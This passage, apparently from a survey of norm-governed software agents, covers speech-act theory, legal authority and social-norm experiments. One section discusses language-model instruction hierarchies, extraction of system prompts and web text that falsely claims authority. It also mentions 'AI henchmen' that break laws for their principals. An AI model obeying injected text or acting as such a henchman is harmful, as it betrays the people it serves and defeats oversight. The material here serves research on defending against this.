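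Logicians have also modelled exercising a power as an update that changes which obligations hold. This builds on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 analysed a legal power as the ability to change legal relations. One such logic uses public announcements as the updates. Dong (2021) replaces these with more general operators, which include announcements as a special case, to cover "softer" acts whose effects other considerations can defeat.

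### Words that bring about what they require

Most acts of issuing are acts of speech or writing, and philosophers of language have asked how an utterance can create an "ought". In Searle's example, Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". Searle argues step by step that Jones has therefore promised, has placed himself under an obligation, is under an obligation, and ought to pay. Langton's *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015) explains both promises and orders by what the philosopher David Lewis called a rule of accommodation. Under this rule, if an utterance can succeed only when something is true, that thing becomes true, provided certain conditions hold. "Go and pick up wood" succeeds as an order only if the hearer ought to pick up wood, so when the speaker has authority, the order makes it true that the hearer ought to.

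Lewis's own example was a master ordering a slave. Langton recognizes that it looks like a refutation, since the slave is surely not obliged to obey. She answers that the order creates a local and relative "ought", which exists under the rules of slavery and can bind someone who should not be bound. Similarly, the market's notice creates an obligation for the purchasing agent to slow down under the market's rules, but it does not establish whether the agent's owner has good reason to respect those rules.

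A speaker can gain authority by accommodation. In an example Langton takes from Richmond Thomason, a group can't decide where to have dinner until one person picks a restaurant and tells another to find two cabs. Nobody objects, so she becomes the leader by acting as if she already were. Speakers can also outsource authority, as parents do when they announce that it is Tidy Up Time once the big hand reaches twelve. Langton argues that hearers help create this authority and can withhold their help. Software agents could be designed to withhold it too, but an agent that never objects will help give authority to anyone who gives orders confidently enough.

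Frank Dignum's *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) brought speech acts into the design of agents, using them to model how some norms come about. It divides norms into conventions, which hold throughout a society, contracts between particular agents, and a private level within each agent. In earlier work, Dignum and Hans Weigand had distinguished three bases for a request: power over the hearer, an authorisation the hearer has given, and charity. If the purchasing agent's contract authorises the operator to demand an audit, the demand creates an obligation at once. A seller who asks for the audit data relies on charity, so the agent has no obligation unless it agrees.

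### Five tests for a would-be norm

An agent that receives a notice sees the utterance but not the power behind it. In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum set out how it might decide whether to believe that a norm is in force. There are two routes. In simplified notation, with *x* the agent, *y* the issuer and *N* the candidate norm:

1. Bel*x*(*M* is in force) ∧ Bel*x*(*M* implies *N*) → Bel*x*(*N* is in force)
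2. Bel*x*(*y* issued *N*) ∧ Bel*x*(*y* has authority over this matter, context and set of addressees) ∧ ¬Bel*x*(*y* acted only for private ends) → Bel*x*(*N* is in force)

The first route is to derive the obligation from a norm the agent already recognises. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts that the market prohibits traders from degrading the service for others. If it knows that the servers slow down once agents exceed 100 queries a minute each, it can derive that limit, and it matters little who pointed this out. It cannot derive a ban on querying at night, because the servers have spare capacity then. Derivation is seldom this simple, because norms are often abstract. Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, observe that institutions state their norms abstractly so that they can govern many situations without modification, so somebody has to translate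 them into concrete constraints. "Degrading the service" might mean a delay of a tenth of a second or a complete outage. Where the translation is open to dispute, the agent has to fall back on the second route and examine the issuer.

The agent checks competence by asking whether the issuer has the authority to regulate the matter. The operator clearly has the authority to limit query rates on its own servers. If it announced that buyers may not keep more than a month's stock in their own warehouses, the agent should conclude that the announcement creates no norm, even if it appears on an official page.

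An issuer with the authority to set a norm may still issue it in the wrong context. The limit of 100 applies while an agent is connected to the market, and the purchasing agent is connected, so the context requirement is met. Suppose the rules also let the operator impose an emergency limit of ten queries while a server is down. If the operator imposes that limit while every server is running, it is competent to set such limits, but the condition for using that power is not met.

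An operator's notice creates an obligation for an agent only if the operator has authority over the group addressed and the agent belongs to that group. The limit applies to the purchasing agent because it trades in the market. A notice addressed to every purchasing program on the internet would be invalid for programs that never joined the market. If the operator lowered the limit for sellers only, the notice would be valid, but the purchasing agent could ignore it because it is a buyer.

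In Conte and colleagues' last test, the agent must not believe that the issuer acted merely from a private wish, because an authority has its powers to protect an interest other than its own. The agent does not have to know what the norm is for. A limit meant to keep the servers running passes this test, but it would fail if the agent learned that a manager had instead set it to slow down a competitor of his brother's firm.

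This last test is the least useful for software. An agent can seldom observe motives, and an owner who dislikes a rule can always suspect bad ones. Many legal systems treat a corruptly made rule as valid until a court sets it aside, so an agent that applied the test strictly would sometimes break norms that are in force. The test is better read as a description of how people come to see a demand as a norm. The other four tests use facts that an operator can publish and an agent can look up: the market's general rules, the operator's powers, the conditions that activate them and the list of members.

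The agent's conclusion about the limit is only a belief, so the limit still applies if the agent wrongly rejects it. Castelfranchi (2013) writes in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* that the subject of a norm can refuse to do the action but cannot cancel the duty.

### Why norms are impersonal

The motive test reflects the impersonality that Castelfranchi considers crucial to how people perceive norms. The issuer must not speak in its own name or for its own wishes, and it must address each subject only as a member of a class. A subject then has less reason to take the demand as a contest of wills and rebel. Castelfranchi illustrates the shift from personal to impersonal with a mother who first tells her child "I don't want that you say dirty words!" and later "One should not say dirty words!"

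In his notation, the subject of a norm believes that *y* has the goal that any member *z* of class C should do action A. The subject then recognises that it belongs to C and derives a goal for itself from the general one. Because the belief covers the other members too, the subject also expects them to comply, which a private instruction to one agent would give it no grounds to expect.

An authority needs signs to show that it is acting impersonally, and Castelfranchi mentions uniforms, symbols of a role and special documents. He regards the change from the prince's thugs to policemen as fundamental in history, though partly hypocritical. In his view, an authority's primary job is to be recognised and to proclaim the norm *as* a norm, so that everybody knows it and nobody mistakes it for a request or an abuse; monitoring and punishment are secondary. The market operator therefore needs a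 fixed page for rules, a digital signature and wording that names a class of agents. If it sent one buyer a message that reads "please go easier on our servers", that buyer might halve its queries, but other agents would have no norm to recognise.

Castelfranchi takes impersonality further than many people would like. A mother tells her child to brush its teeth because she wants to prevent decay, but the child brushes because she said so. He argues that governments treat citizens in much the same way, since they ask citizens to obey a rule, not to agree with its purpose. He thinks some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can understand the grounds of every public rule. He also admits that it is dangerous, because subjects who hand over their judgment cannot easily tell whether a rule serves the common good or the people who made it.

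### Reasons that do not depend on content

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two features of the reason for acting that an authority's order is meant to give, in *Essays on Bentham* (1982). The reason is content-independent, which means that a commander may issue orders that have nothing in common and still intend each to be a reason for acting simply because he issued it. If the operator changes the limit from 100 to 80, an agent that accepts the operator's authority has a reason to stay under 80, although nothing about the number 80 has changed. The reason is also peremptory, which means that the commander intends it to cut short the hearer's own deliberation about whether the act is a good idea. Hart had earlier distinguished obligation from coercion in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money, in the sense that the threat forces him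 to, but has no obligation to do so.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), explained how it could be rational to accept a content-independent reason. He argued that authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to their subjects, and that a directive then replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The purchasing agent has a reason to query quickly, because it may catch a bargain, and a reason to hold back, because heavy traffic slows the market for everyone, including itself. The operator already weighed both when choosing the limit of 100, so if the agent adds the limit to its own estimate of the traffic, it counts the traffic twice. However, the limit replaces only the reasons that the operator was supposed to weigh. If the agent is buying parts for a failing hospital ventilator, and the operator's power does not extend to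 weighing medical emergencies, the emergency is still a reason to query quickly.

If an authority's directives replace other reasons for acting, people must obey some directives that are mistaken. An authority that bound people only when it was right would bind them only to what they should do anyway. Raz allowed people to disregard clear mistakes, which can be small. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the sum is plainly wrong, though perhaps by very little. An error of thousands might be noticeable only to someone who redid the whole addition. An agent could likewise reject a notice that sets the limit at minus 100 without rechecking the calculation behind every other limit.

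Under Raz's main test of legitimacy, the normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over a person if that person would better comply with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Suppose the purchasing agent would choose a harmless speed on 70 days out of 100 by judging the traffic itself, and on 90 by keeping to the operator's limit. The operator passes the test for this agent, but might fail it for another agent that had live readings from every server. Raz accepted that the same authority can therefore be legitimate for only some people and on only some subjects.

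Robert Paul Wolff had denied that any of this could be reconciled with autonomy. *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and holds that people have a duty to decide for themselves what they ought to do. An autonomous person may do what another tells him, but not *because* he has been told. Wolff imagines a sinking ship on which the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats. A passenger may do as the captain says because he sees that everyone else is obeying and that confusion would lead to deaths. In Wolff's view, that passenger has made up his own mind, taking the orders into account as facts, and so is not obeying the captain.

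Defenders of Raz reply that deciding for oneself includes deciding when to rely on somebody else. A passenger who knows nothing about lifeboats serves his own reasons best by treating the captain's word as settling the matter, and if he reconsiders each order he loses most of the benefit. He still judges whether this captain deserves such trust. Raz later added that on some matters, such as whom to marry, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, and on these the captain has no authority however wise he is. An owner's natural and sound response to Wolff would be that no comparable value is at stake in how often a program checks the price of bearings.

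Stephen Darwall raises a different objection to the normal justification thesis. A person might save much better for retirement by treating a financial expert's advice as binding, yet the expert has no right to obedience and no standing to complain if the client ignores it. The thesis therefore seems to explain when deference is wise, but not why it is owed. In the market, it is owed because the purchasing firm signed a contract when it joined.

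### Whose instructions count for a language model

A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions and call tools, receives nearly all its input as text. Its developer's instructions, its user's request and the web pages it reads all enter the same sequence of words. Conventional programs keep commands and data apart, but developers have to teach a language model which words carry authority.

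In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a general method that ranks system messages, in which developers set up an application, above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools. For instructions that agreed, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, this way, its resistance to attempts to extract the system message rose by 63%. It also resisted kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

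OpenAI has since published a fuller ranking in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The late 2025 version puts root-level rules that nobody can override at the top, followed by system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and, last, guidelines that the context can override. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat instructions inside them as information. A developer or user can delegate authority to such a source, for instance by asking the model to follow the steps in a file. This is effectively a "counts as" rule, since the file's sentences become instructions when someone with the authority to delegate does so.

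Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, "operators" (businesses that build products on the model) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though the ranking isn't strict. It should treat an operator's instructions like those of a fairly trusted employer. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, for example, the instruction may look odd out of context, but Claude should assume a plausible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, and it may refuse even Anthropic if asked to do something seriously unethical, so the authority is content-independent only within limits. Anthropic also explains its reasons at length because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with them, whereas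 Castelfranchi describes subjects who obey without sharing the purpose.

Models have not always respected these rankings. *IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, has 3,538 examples across nine tasks, whose instructions either agree or conflict. The best open-source model tested resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Yilin Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting demands, such as answering in upper or lower case, one in the system message and the other in the user's. This placement did not reliably determine which demand the models followed. They often favoured one format whichever message it appeared in. Attributing a demand to a person in authority, an expert or a majority influenced them more than its placement did.

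These results are for models from early 2025, and training has since improved performance. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on conflicts of this kind raised GPT-5 mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. This is a large gain, but an agent with that score that reads thousands of pages a day would still fail many times.

*Control Illusion*'s finding about rank and expertise is troubling because anyone can write text that claims to come from an authority. The writer of a web page can imitate a developer's tone or call the page official. Evidence from outside the text is safer, such as the channel a message arrived through or a signature that ordinary software has checked before the model reads the message.

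Following its ranking of instructions perfectly would not be enough for a model to recognise norms. If the purchasing agent runs on a language model, it receives the market's notice as tool output, which has no more authority in the ranking than a description of a bearing, even though the notice is valid and binds the agent's owner. The ranking determines whom the agent works for, but not which bodies have authority over its principals. The agent therefore has to treat the notice as information about a norm and work out what its owner would want done about it. The same is true of the rules that websites publish for visiting programs.

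### Can the law address an AI agent?

Legislatures are the most familiar authorities, and so far they have addressed people and organisations. If the purchasing agent breaks a law, the legal consequences fall on the firm. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that this will not be enough once agents can do most of what a person can do at a computer. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. Human subordinates sometimes refuse illegal orders, which limits what a corrupt employer or official can do. Replacing them with obedient agents would remove that limit. They therefore want developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally, especially agents that work for governments.

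They also propose that the law impose duties on the agents themselves. An agent would be a legal actor, able to have duties and breach them, but not a legal person that can own property or sue. In terms of the earlier tests, legislatures would extend their authority to new addressees. The proposal does not depend on whether the agent minds being punished, because the agent would be designed to comply. Principals could also remain liable.

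Requiring developers and owners to build and use law-abiding agents would achieve much of the practical aim of placing duties on the agents themselves, and a sceptic can argue that a duty has no effect without a sanction on its bearer. But direct duties have the advantage of letting courts ask whether an agent's conduct was unlawful even where no human intended or foresaw it. Many offences depend on what the actor knew or intended, so courts would have to develop a way of attributing knowledge and intention to software.

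Interpretation is a harder problem. Laws are vague and differ between countries, and human officials often decline to enforce them to the letter. An agent that refused whenever a court might find a breach would be useless, while one that resolved every doubt in its owner's favour would help with wrongdoing whenever the law was unclear. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, therefore treats methods of legal interpretation as something for AI systems to learn alongside the content of the rules. Laws can also be unjust. An agent that followed every law in a tyranny would serve the tyrant, so O'Keefe and colleagues' argument is strongest where courts and legislatures are legitimate.

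Designers would also have to decide which obligations count as "law". Deliberately crashing the market's servers is a crime in many countries, so a law-following purchasing agent would refuse to do it even if its owner told it to. Sending 101 queries in a minute is probably just a breach of contract. Firms sometimes openly break contracts and pay the damages, and an owner might reasonably want to keep that option.

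## Informing an agent of a norm that already exists

Suppose the purchasing agent joins the market a month after the operator issued the limit of 100 queries a minute. It never opens the rules page, and it checks forty sellers every ten seconds, so it violates the limit from its first minute. Then a seller tells it about the limit. If the agent trusts the seller, it comes to believe that the limit exists. The message creates no obligation, because the limit already applied.

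### Reports can be true or false

When the seller repeats the words of the operator's notice, the sentence only describes the norm. Von Wright called such a description a norm-proposition. It is true if the norm is in force and false otherwise. The operator's notice could take effect or fail to, but it was not true or false in this sense.

The operator can also inform agents of a norm without issuing one. If the market's rules give legal effect only to the rules page, the operator's help page just reports the limit. When the operator lowers the limit to 60 on the rules page but forgets to update the help page, the limit is 60 and the help page is wrong.

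Reports that something is allowed need more care. If a seller tells the agent that it may query freely at night, the seller may mean that the operator has expressly permitted this, or only that nobody has prohibited it. Von Wright called these strong and weak permission. A weak permission ends when the operator issues a prohibition that covers the night. A strong permission would conflict with the new prohibition, and the operator would have to withdraw the permission or decide which of the two prevails. An agent planning next month's purchases should therefore ask which kind the seller means.

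### Taking over another agent's belief

The tests of authority that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum proposed concern whoever issued the norm, so the seller doesn't have to pass them. Their theory also lets one agent take over a normative belief from another. With *x* as the purchasing agent, *y* as the seller and *N* as the norm, one can write the step in simplified form:

Bel*x*(Bel*y*(*N* is in force)) ∧ Bel*x*(*y* is credible about *N*) → Bel*x*(*N* is in force)

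The agent needs to believe that the seller is sincere and in a position to know whether the norm exists. A seller that lost its account for exceeding the limit is probably well informed, whatever its standing in the market.

The formula leaves out degrees of credibility. Suppose the agent starts with a 20% estimate that the market has a limit of 100. It expects a typical seller to report a limit 90% of the time if there is one, and 10% of the time if there isn't, through error or mischief. By Bayes' rule, a seller's report raises the estimate to 69%. A report from a second seller with independent knowledge would raise it to 95%, but one from a seller repeating what the first had told it would add nothing. If the first report came instead from a rival buyer that would claim a limit 60% of the time even when none existed, the estimate would rise only to 27%.

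Researchers who study messages to people also separate the source from the content. Tang, Rhodes and colleagues (2021) treat the use of a credible source as a separate technique in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, their review of trials with health workers. In a market, the informer can often make its own credibility unimportant by pointing to the rules page, which the agent can check.

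When a norm changes, somebody has to tell the whole population. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe three ways to do so: broadcasting the change, keeping a common source that alerts agents to new information, and telling some agents who then tell others. They warn that with the last method some agents may not hear in time. Suppose the purchasing agent sends 80 queries a minute, and the operator lowers the limit to 60 at noon. If the agent doesn't learn of the change until three, it will have violated the new limit for three hours while believing that it complied.

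### Why copying conduct is not adopting a norm

The purchasing agent could also slow down without hearing about the limit. Suppose it notices that other buyers check each seller's price every thirty seconds and does the same. With forty sellers, it now sends 80 queries a minute, which is within the limit. If it later starts buying from eighty sellers at the same interval, it will send 160 a minute and violate the limit, because it copied the interval and never learned the rule. If the other buyers speed up, it will speed up with them. It also has no reason to regard a faster agent as a violator, and it can't tell a newcomer what the limit is.

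An agent can treat others' behavior as evidence of a norm, but it also needs evidence that distinguishes a norm from a habit. If many buyers with different needs stop just short of 100 checks, or if sellers complain about buyers who go over, a limit is a better explanation than a shared preference for checking slowly.

Some researchers use "norm" to mean the shared behaviour itself. In the simulations that Morris-Martin and colleagues review, a norm emerges once a set percentage of agents follow the same strategy. They note that agents may then be confused about which norm prevails, because different groups may have settled on different ones. Explicitly reporting a norm avoids some of that confusion by giving agents one statement they can check and correct.

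### Five things an informer can report

A seller that wants the purchasing agent to slow down could tell it any of the following:

| Report | Example | An agent it can move |
|---|---|---|
| The norm exists | "The market has a limit of 100" | One that prefers lawful plans and didn't know of the limit |
| The norm applies here | "The limit covers buyers as well as sellers" | One that knew of the limit but thought it was exempt |
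| What violation costs | "The fine is 500 euros" | One that compares plans by cost, even if it has no respect for rules |
| What others do | "Most buyers send about 80" | One that treats other agents' choices as a guide to its own |
| What others approve of | "Sellers dislike buyers who flood them with queries" | One that needs the sellers' goodwill |

The third report may change the behavior of even a program that ranks plans only by price and delivery date, if its owner has told it to count fines as part of the price. A program that always obeys known rules needs only to learn that the limit exists and applies to it. If it already knows both, being told that most buyers comply should not change its behavior, unless it had misread the rule. Other agents' behavior can also matter because the agent's best choice depends on what they do, as with traffic on a shared road.

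Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that people who learn how others behave also revise their beliefs about what others approve of and what is morally right. Someone who hears that most visitors to a library whisper will probably conclude that talking loudly there is wrong. An informer that reports only a habit may therefore lead people to believe in a norm that nobody issued and few would support.

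### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Psychologists have mainly tested the last two kinds of report. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, or what most people do, from injunctive norms, or what most people approve or disapprove of. Only the injunctive kind resembles a norm in the sense that the market's limit is one. The theory predicts that whichever kind a person is paying attention to will affect their behavior more.

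Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park provided a test, because visitors were taking home pieces of its fossilised wood. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, placed 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths and put a sign at the start of each path. They counted the missing pieces after two hours, replaced them and changed the sign. Over five weekends, 2,655 visitors passed one of four signs:

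| Wording of the sign | Type | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | injunctive | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | injunctive | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | descriptive | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | descriptive | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |

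Theft was significantly lower with the "please don't" sign than with the other three signs combined, and significantly higher with the sign about past thefts than with the other three combined. However, the difference between the two descriptive signs was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also did not test a path without a sign, so it cannot show that mentioning past thefts caused more theft than having no sign.

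Only 55 pieces disappeared in the whole experiment, and the statistical tests treated each piece as a separate case, although one family might have taken several. The injunctive signs were also pleas from the park and did not directly report what other people thought. Their effect may have come as much from reminding visitors of the park's rule as from making them think of other people's disapproval.

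The evidence from littering is also mixed. In the original 1990 research, people littered less in clean places than in littered ones, and least where a single piece of litter drew attention to how clean the place was. *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that a 2021 replication also found less littering in clean places, but that the single piece of litter had the opposite effect.

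### Electricity bills and the neighbours

Telling people what others do can also lead those who already behave better than average to behave worse. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the households' electricity meters and left messages on their doors that compared each household's use with the neighbourhood average and gave tips for saving energy. A randomly chosen half of the households also received a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less than average and frowned if they had used more.

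| Household | Message | Daily use before and after (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | comparison only | 21.47 → 20.25 |
| Above average | comparison and frown | 20.63 → 18.91 |
| Below average | comparison only | 10.38 → 11.27 |
| Below average | comparison and smile | 10.34 → 10.58 |

Low users who saw only the comparison increased their use by 0.89 kWh a day, while the small rise among those who also saw a smiley face was not statistically significant. Schultz and colleagues concluded that people tend to move towards the average from both above and below, and that a sign of approval keeps low users from increasing their use.

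Part of this pattern would have appeared without any message. Some households use unusually little electricity in a given fortnight because the family is away, and use more when it comes back. Similarly, some high users have had a fortnight of unusually high use and then return to their normal level. Because every household got a message, the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the comparison. The smile was randomly assigned, so its effect can be tested fairly. The published statistics imply that low users' consumption rose by about 0.65 kWh more without the smile than with it, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.45 kWh, so the difference could easily be chance.

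*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) found no rebound in far larger randomised trials, which covered 600,000 American households. Some households received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The letters reduced consumption by 2.0% on average, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20% would. The heaviest tenth of users saved 6.3%, and the lightest tenth still saved 0.3%. The letters also rated households with categories of approval, but these ratings played an insignificant part in keeping low users from using more. The saving is well established, but there is much weaker evidence that a rebound occurs or that a smiley face prevents it.

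### Do norm messages work in general?

Reviews of the field disagree about how much informing people of norms affects their behaviour. *A meta-analysis of field-experiments using social norms to promote pro-environmental behaviors* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) combined 91 field experiments with 227,730 participants and found a positive average effect compared with no treatment. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 studies of health behaviour with 85,759 participants and initially found a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Small studies with positive results were overrepresented, which suggests that unsuccessful ones were not published. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.01.

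Results still varied widely. In one large trial, letters comparing health professionals' prescribing with that of their peers had an effect of 0.34 after two years. In another, messages encouraging American veterans to keep their appointments had almost no effect. Sarah Flecke, one of the researchers, asked in a University of Innsbruck statement whether it matters how far a person's beliefs differ from the actual norm. Few of the studies checked whether the message had changed anyone's beliefs, so when a message failed, it is usually unclear whether people disbelieved it, already knew the norm or didn't care.

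Telling people what others do tends to influence their behaviour more than telling them what is right. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) ranks interventions that target descriptive norms above those that target injunctive norms, and places those that supply knowledge near the bottom. The University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions* describes a similar result from ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies, though the effects were generally small.

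These findings are weak evidence about how the purchasing agent would respond, because it knew nothing about the limit. Visitors to the Petrified Forest presumably knew that they shouldn't steal, and people who skip their vegetables have usually heard that they should eat them. If the agent prefers lawful plans, one credible message could cut its queries from 240 a minute to 80, a much larger change than any of these campaigns produced. If it already knew about the limit and exceeded it because it benefited from doing so, another reminder would probably do nothing.

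### When reports do harm

A false report can make an agent comply with a norm that doesn't exist. If the limit is 60 but the seller reports 50, the purchasing agent may slow down more than it needs to and miss bargains. An outdated report can lead the agent to exceed the limit, as when the help page still gives the old limit of 100. The operator might reasonably waive the fine for an agent that relied on the help page, but the agent has still violated the norm. A report is safer if it includes its source, the date and the version of the rule, so that the agent knows when to check again.

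Accurate reports can also do harm if they reveal how common violations are. Suppose the operator complains publicly that 70% of buyers exceed the limit. An agent that was unsure whether the operator enforces the limit now has some reason to think it doesn't. The agent may also conclude that the servers will be slow whatever it does, so its own restraint achieves little. Both inferences are reasonable, even for an agent with no urge to conform.

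One remedy is to report a change instead of a level, for example that the share of violators has fallen from 90% to 70% in a month. Psychologists call this a dynamic norm. *Unpacking dynamic norms* (2026), a meta-analysis of 79 studies, describes the effects of such messages on environmental behaviour as inconsistent, perhaps partly because researchers have worded them so differently. This remedy also requires a real trend to report.

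A sign at Petrified Forest National Park warned of "theft losses of petrified wood of 14 tons a year". The figure was accurate, but Cialdini and colleagues point out that fewer than 5% of visitors took any wood. In a separate field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, the theft rate in the control condition was 2.1%. The losses were large because the park had about a million visitors a year. A visitor who read only about the tonnage could easily have concluded that stealing was normal. The park's managers kept the sign after Cialdini and colleagues reported their results, because visitors had told rangers in interviews that learning about the thefts would make them less likely to steal.

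### When informing is manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. For beliefs, the ideals include truth and proper attention to the evidence. The park's sign misled visitors but was not manipulative on this account, since the managers weren't trying to mislead anybody. A seller that invents a limit of 50 to slow down a buyer is manipulating the buyer, even if the buyer recognizes the lie.

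A true report can also be manipulative. Suppose the seller tells the agent that the fine is 500 euros but deliberately leaves out that the operator abolished it for first offences last week. The amount may be correct, but the seller intends the agent to believe wrongly that a first offence would be fined.

However, selection alone is not enough, because every informer has to leave something out. Cialdini and colleagues advise communicators to draw attention only to the kind of norm that supports their goal. A park that follows this advice will ask visitors not to take wood, without telling them the number of thefts. This seems acceptable, because the number of thefts has no bearing on whether taking wood is allowed or why it does damage. Telling visitors that almost nobody steals would be harder to defend if most of them did.

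Operators often keep their detection rates secret, which leaves agents uncertain about the risk of a fine. This need not be manipulation, since an agent can know that it lacks this information and take that into account. But an operator would be manipulating agents if it hinted that it checks every query when it checks one in a thousand.

A selfish motive doesn't make a report manipulative. A rival buyer might tell the purchasing agent about the limit of 100 only because it wants faster servers for itself. If the limit is in force and the rival hides nothing that matters to the decision, the agent gains a true belief and can decide for itself what to do.

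## From knowing a norm to following it

The seller has told the purchasing agent that the market allows 100 queries a minute. The agent believes this but may still keep sending 240. Like its belief that forty sellers stock a certain bearing, its belief about the limit changes what it does only when it is relevant to something the agent wants. In the theory of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, an autonomous agent therefore accepts a norm only if it believes that fulfilling the norm will serve a goal it already has.

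### A reason to accept

With *x* as the agent, *N* as the norm and *p* as one of the agent's existing goals, a simplified version of their acceptance rule is:

Bel*x*(*N* is in force) ∧ Bel*x*(fulfilling *N* serves *p*) ∧ Goal*x*(*p*) → NGoal*x*(fulfil *N*)

NGoal stands for a normative goal, which the agent holds only while the conditions on the left remain true. Suppose the purchasing agent believes the limit is in force and that the operator closes the accounts of buyers who exceed it. If the agent wants to keep its account, it has a reason to stay under 100, and it accepts the limit. If its owner plans to leave the market on Friday, the account may be worthless to the agent by Thursday night. In that case the agent will drop the normative goal, although it still believes the limit is in force.

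The seller supplied the first belief by reporting the limit. The operator can supply the second by attaching a consequence to violations, and the owner can change the third condition by changing what the agent wants. Because the second condition is a belief, the agent can also accept a norm by mistake, for example if it thinks the operator closes accounts when the operator only sends warnings.

Castelfranchi resists the conclusion that the rule reduces norms to the agent's own desires. He complains that many sociological and organisational accounts treat norms only as devices that remove some of an agent's options or make them less attractive. In his view, norms also give agents goals that they might never have formed by themselves. Suppose the market obliges buyers to report counterfeit parts. An agent that accepts this obligation does so for its own reasons, but the goal of reporting counterfeits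 comes from the market. The agent needs a new plan to achieve it, because no plan for buying cheap bearings includes that step.

An agent that joins a market takes on many rules at once. In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno have the agent first compare the goals that membership would help with the goals that its new duties would hinder. It joins if the first set is at least as important to it as the second. If cheap bearings matter more to the purchasing agent than fast price checks, it joins and adopts all the rules that apply to buyers. Adopting the rules here only means adding them to the agent's list. The agent decides whether to fulfil each rule when it applies, so it can adopt the market's rules and later reject the limit.

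The same researchers dispute the requirement that an issuer not act for private ends. A businessman makes most of his company's rules to earn a profit, and employees adopt them to keep their jobs. Likewise, the purchasing agent can have a good reason to accept the limit even if the operator set it only to save money on servers.

### Accepted but not followed

When an agent accepts a norm, it adds a goal to those it already has, and it may drop that goal before acting on it, most likely because another goal matters more. Suppose a hospital needs a ventilator part within the hour and the purchasing agent can find one sooner by sending 240 queries a minute. According to Castelfranchi, an agent in this position may weigh the probability and size of the punishment, the importance it gives to respecting the norm, and the other consequences of a violation. People also weigh how guilty they would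 feel. Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, gives the example of a robot lawnmower that must keep away from lakes for its own protection but can avoid hitting a child only by turning towards a lake. Avoiding the child is clearly more important than following the norm.

Two norms that the agent has accepted may also conflict. If the purchasing firm has promised a hospital that it will check all 150 suppliers within a minute of an emergency call, its agent has to violate either the promise or the limit, however much it respects norms.

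The agent may also believe that the norm does not apply to it. The limit covers agents connected to the market, so the purchasing agent may conclude that it is exempt if it sends its queries through a partner firm's connection. If it is wrong, it violates the limit while still meaning to respect it.

Some norms are impossible to fulfil at a particular time. A buyer may accept the duty to pay within three days and then find that its bank has frozen its account. An agent can also fail by accident after it has decided to comply. For example, the purchasing agent may slow down to 80 queries a minute but still send 160 when the servers are slow, because its network software repeats any query that gets no answer within a second.

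An operator that sees only the violation cannot tell which of these happened, although they call for different responses. A higher fine may be enough to settle a conflict of goals, but it does not help an agent that cannot comply because its bank account is frozen. An agent that wrongly thinks it is exempt would comply if somebody corrected it.

### Nine ways to decide

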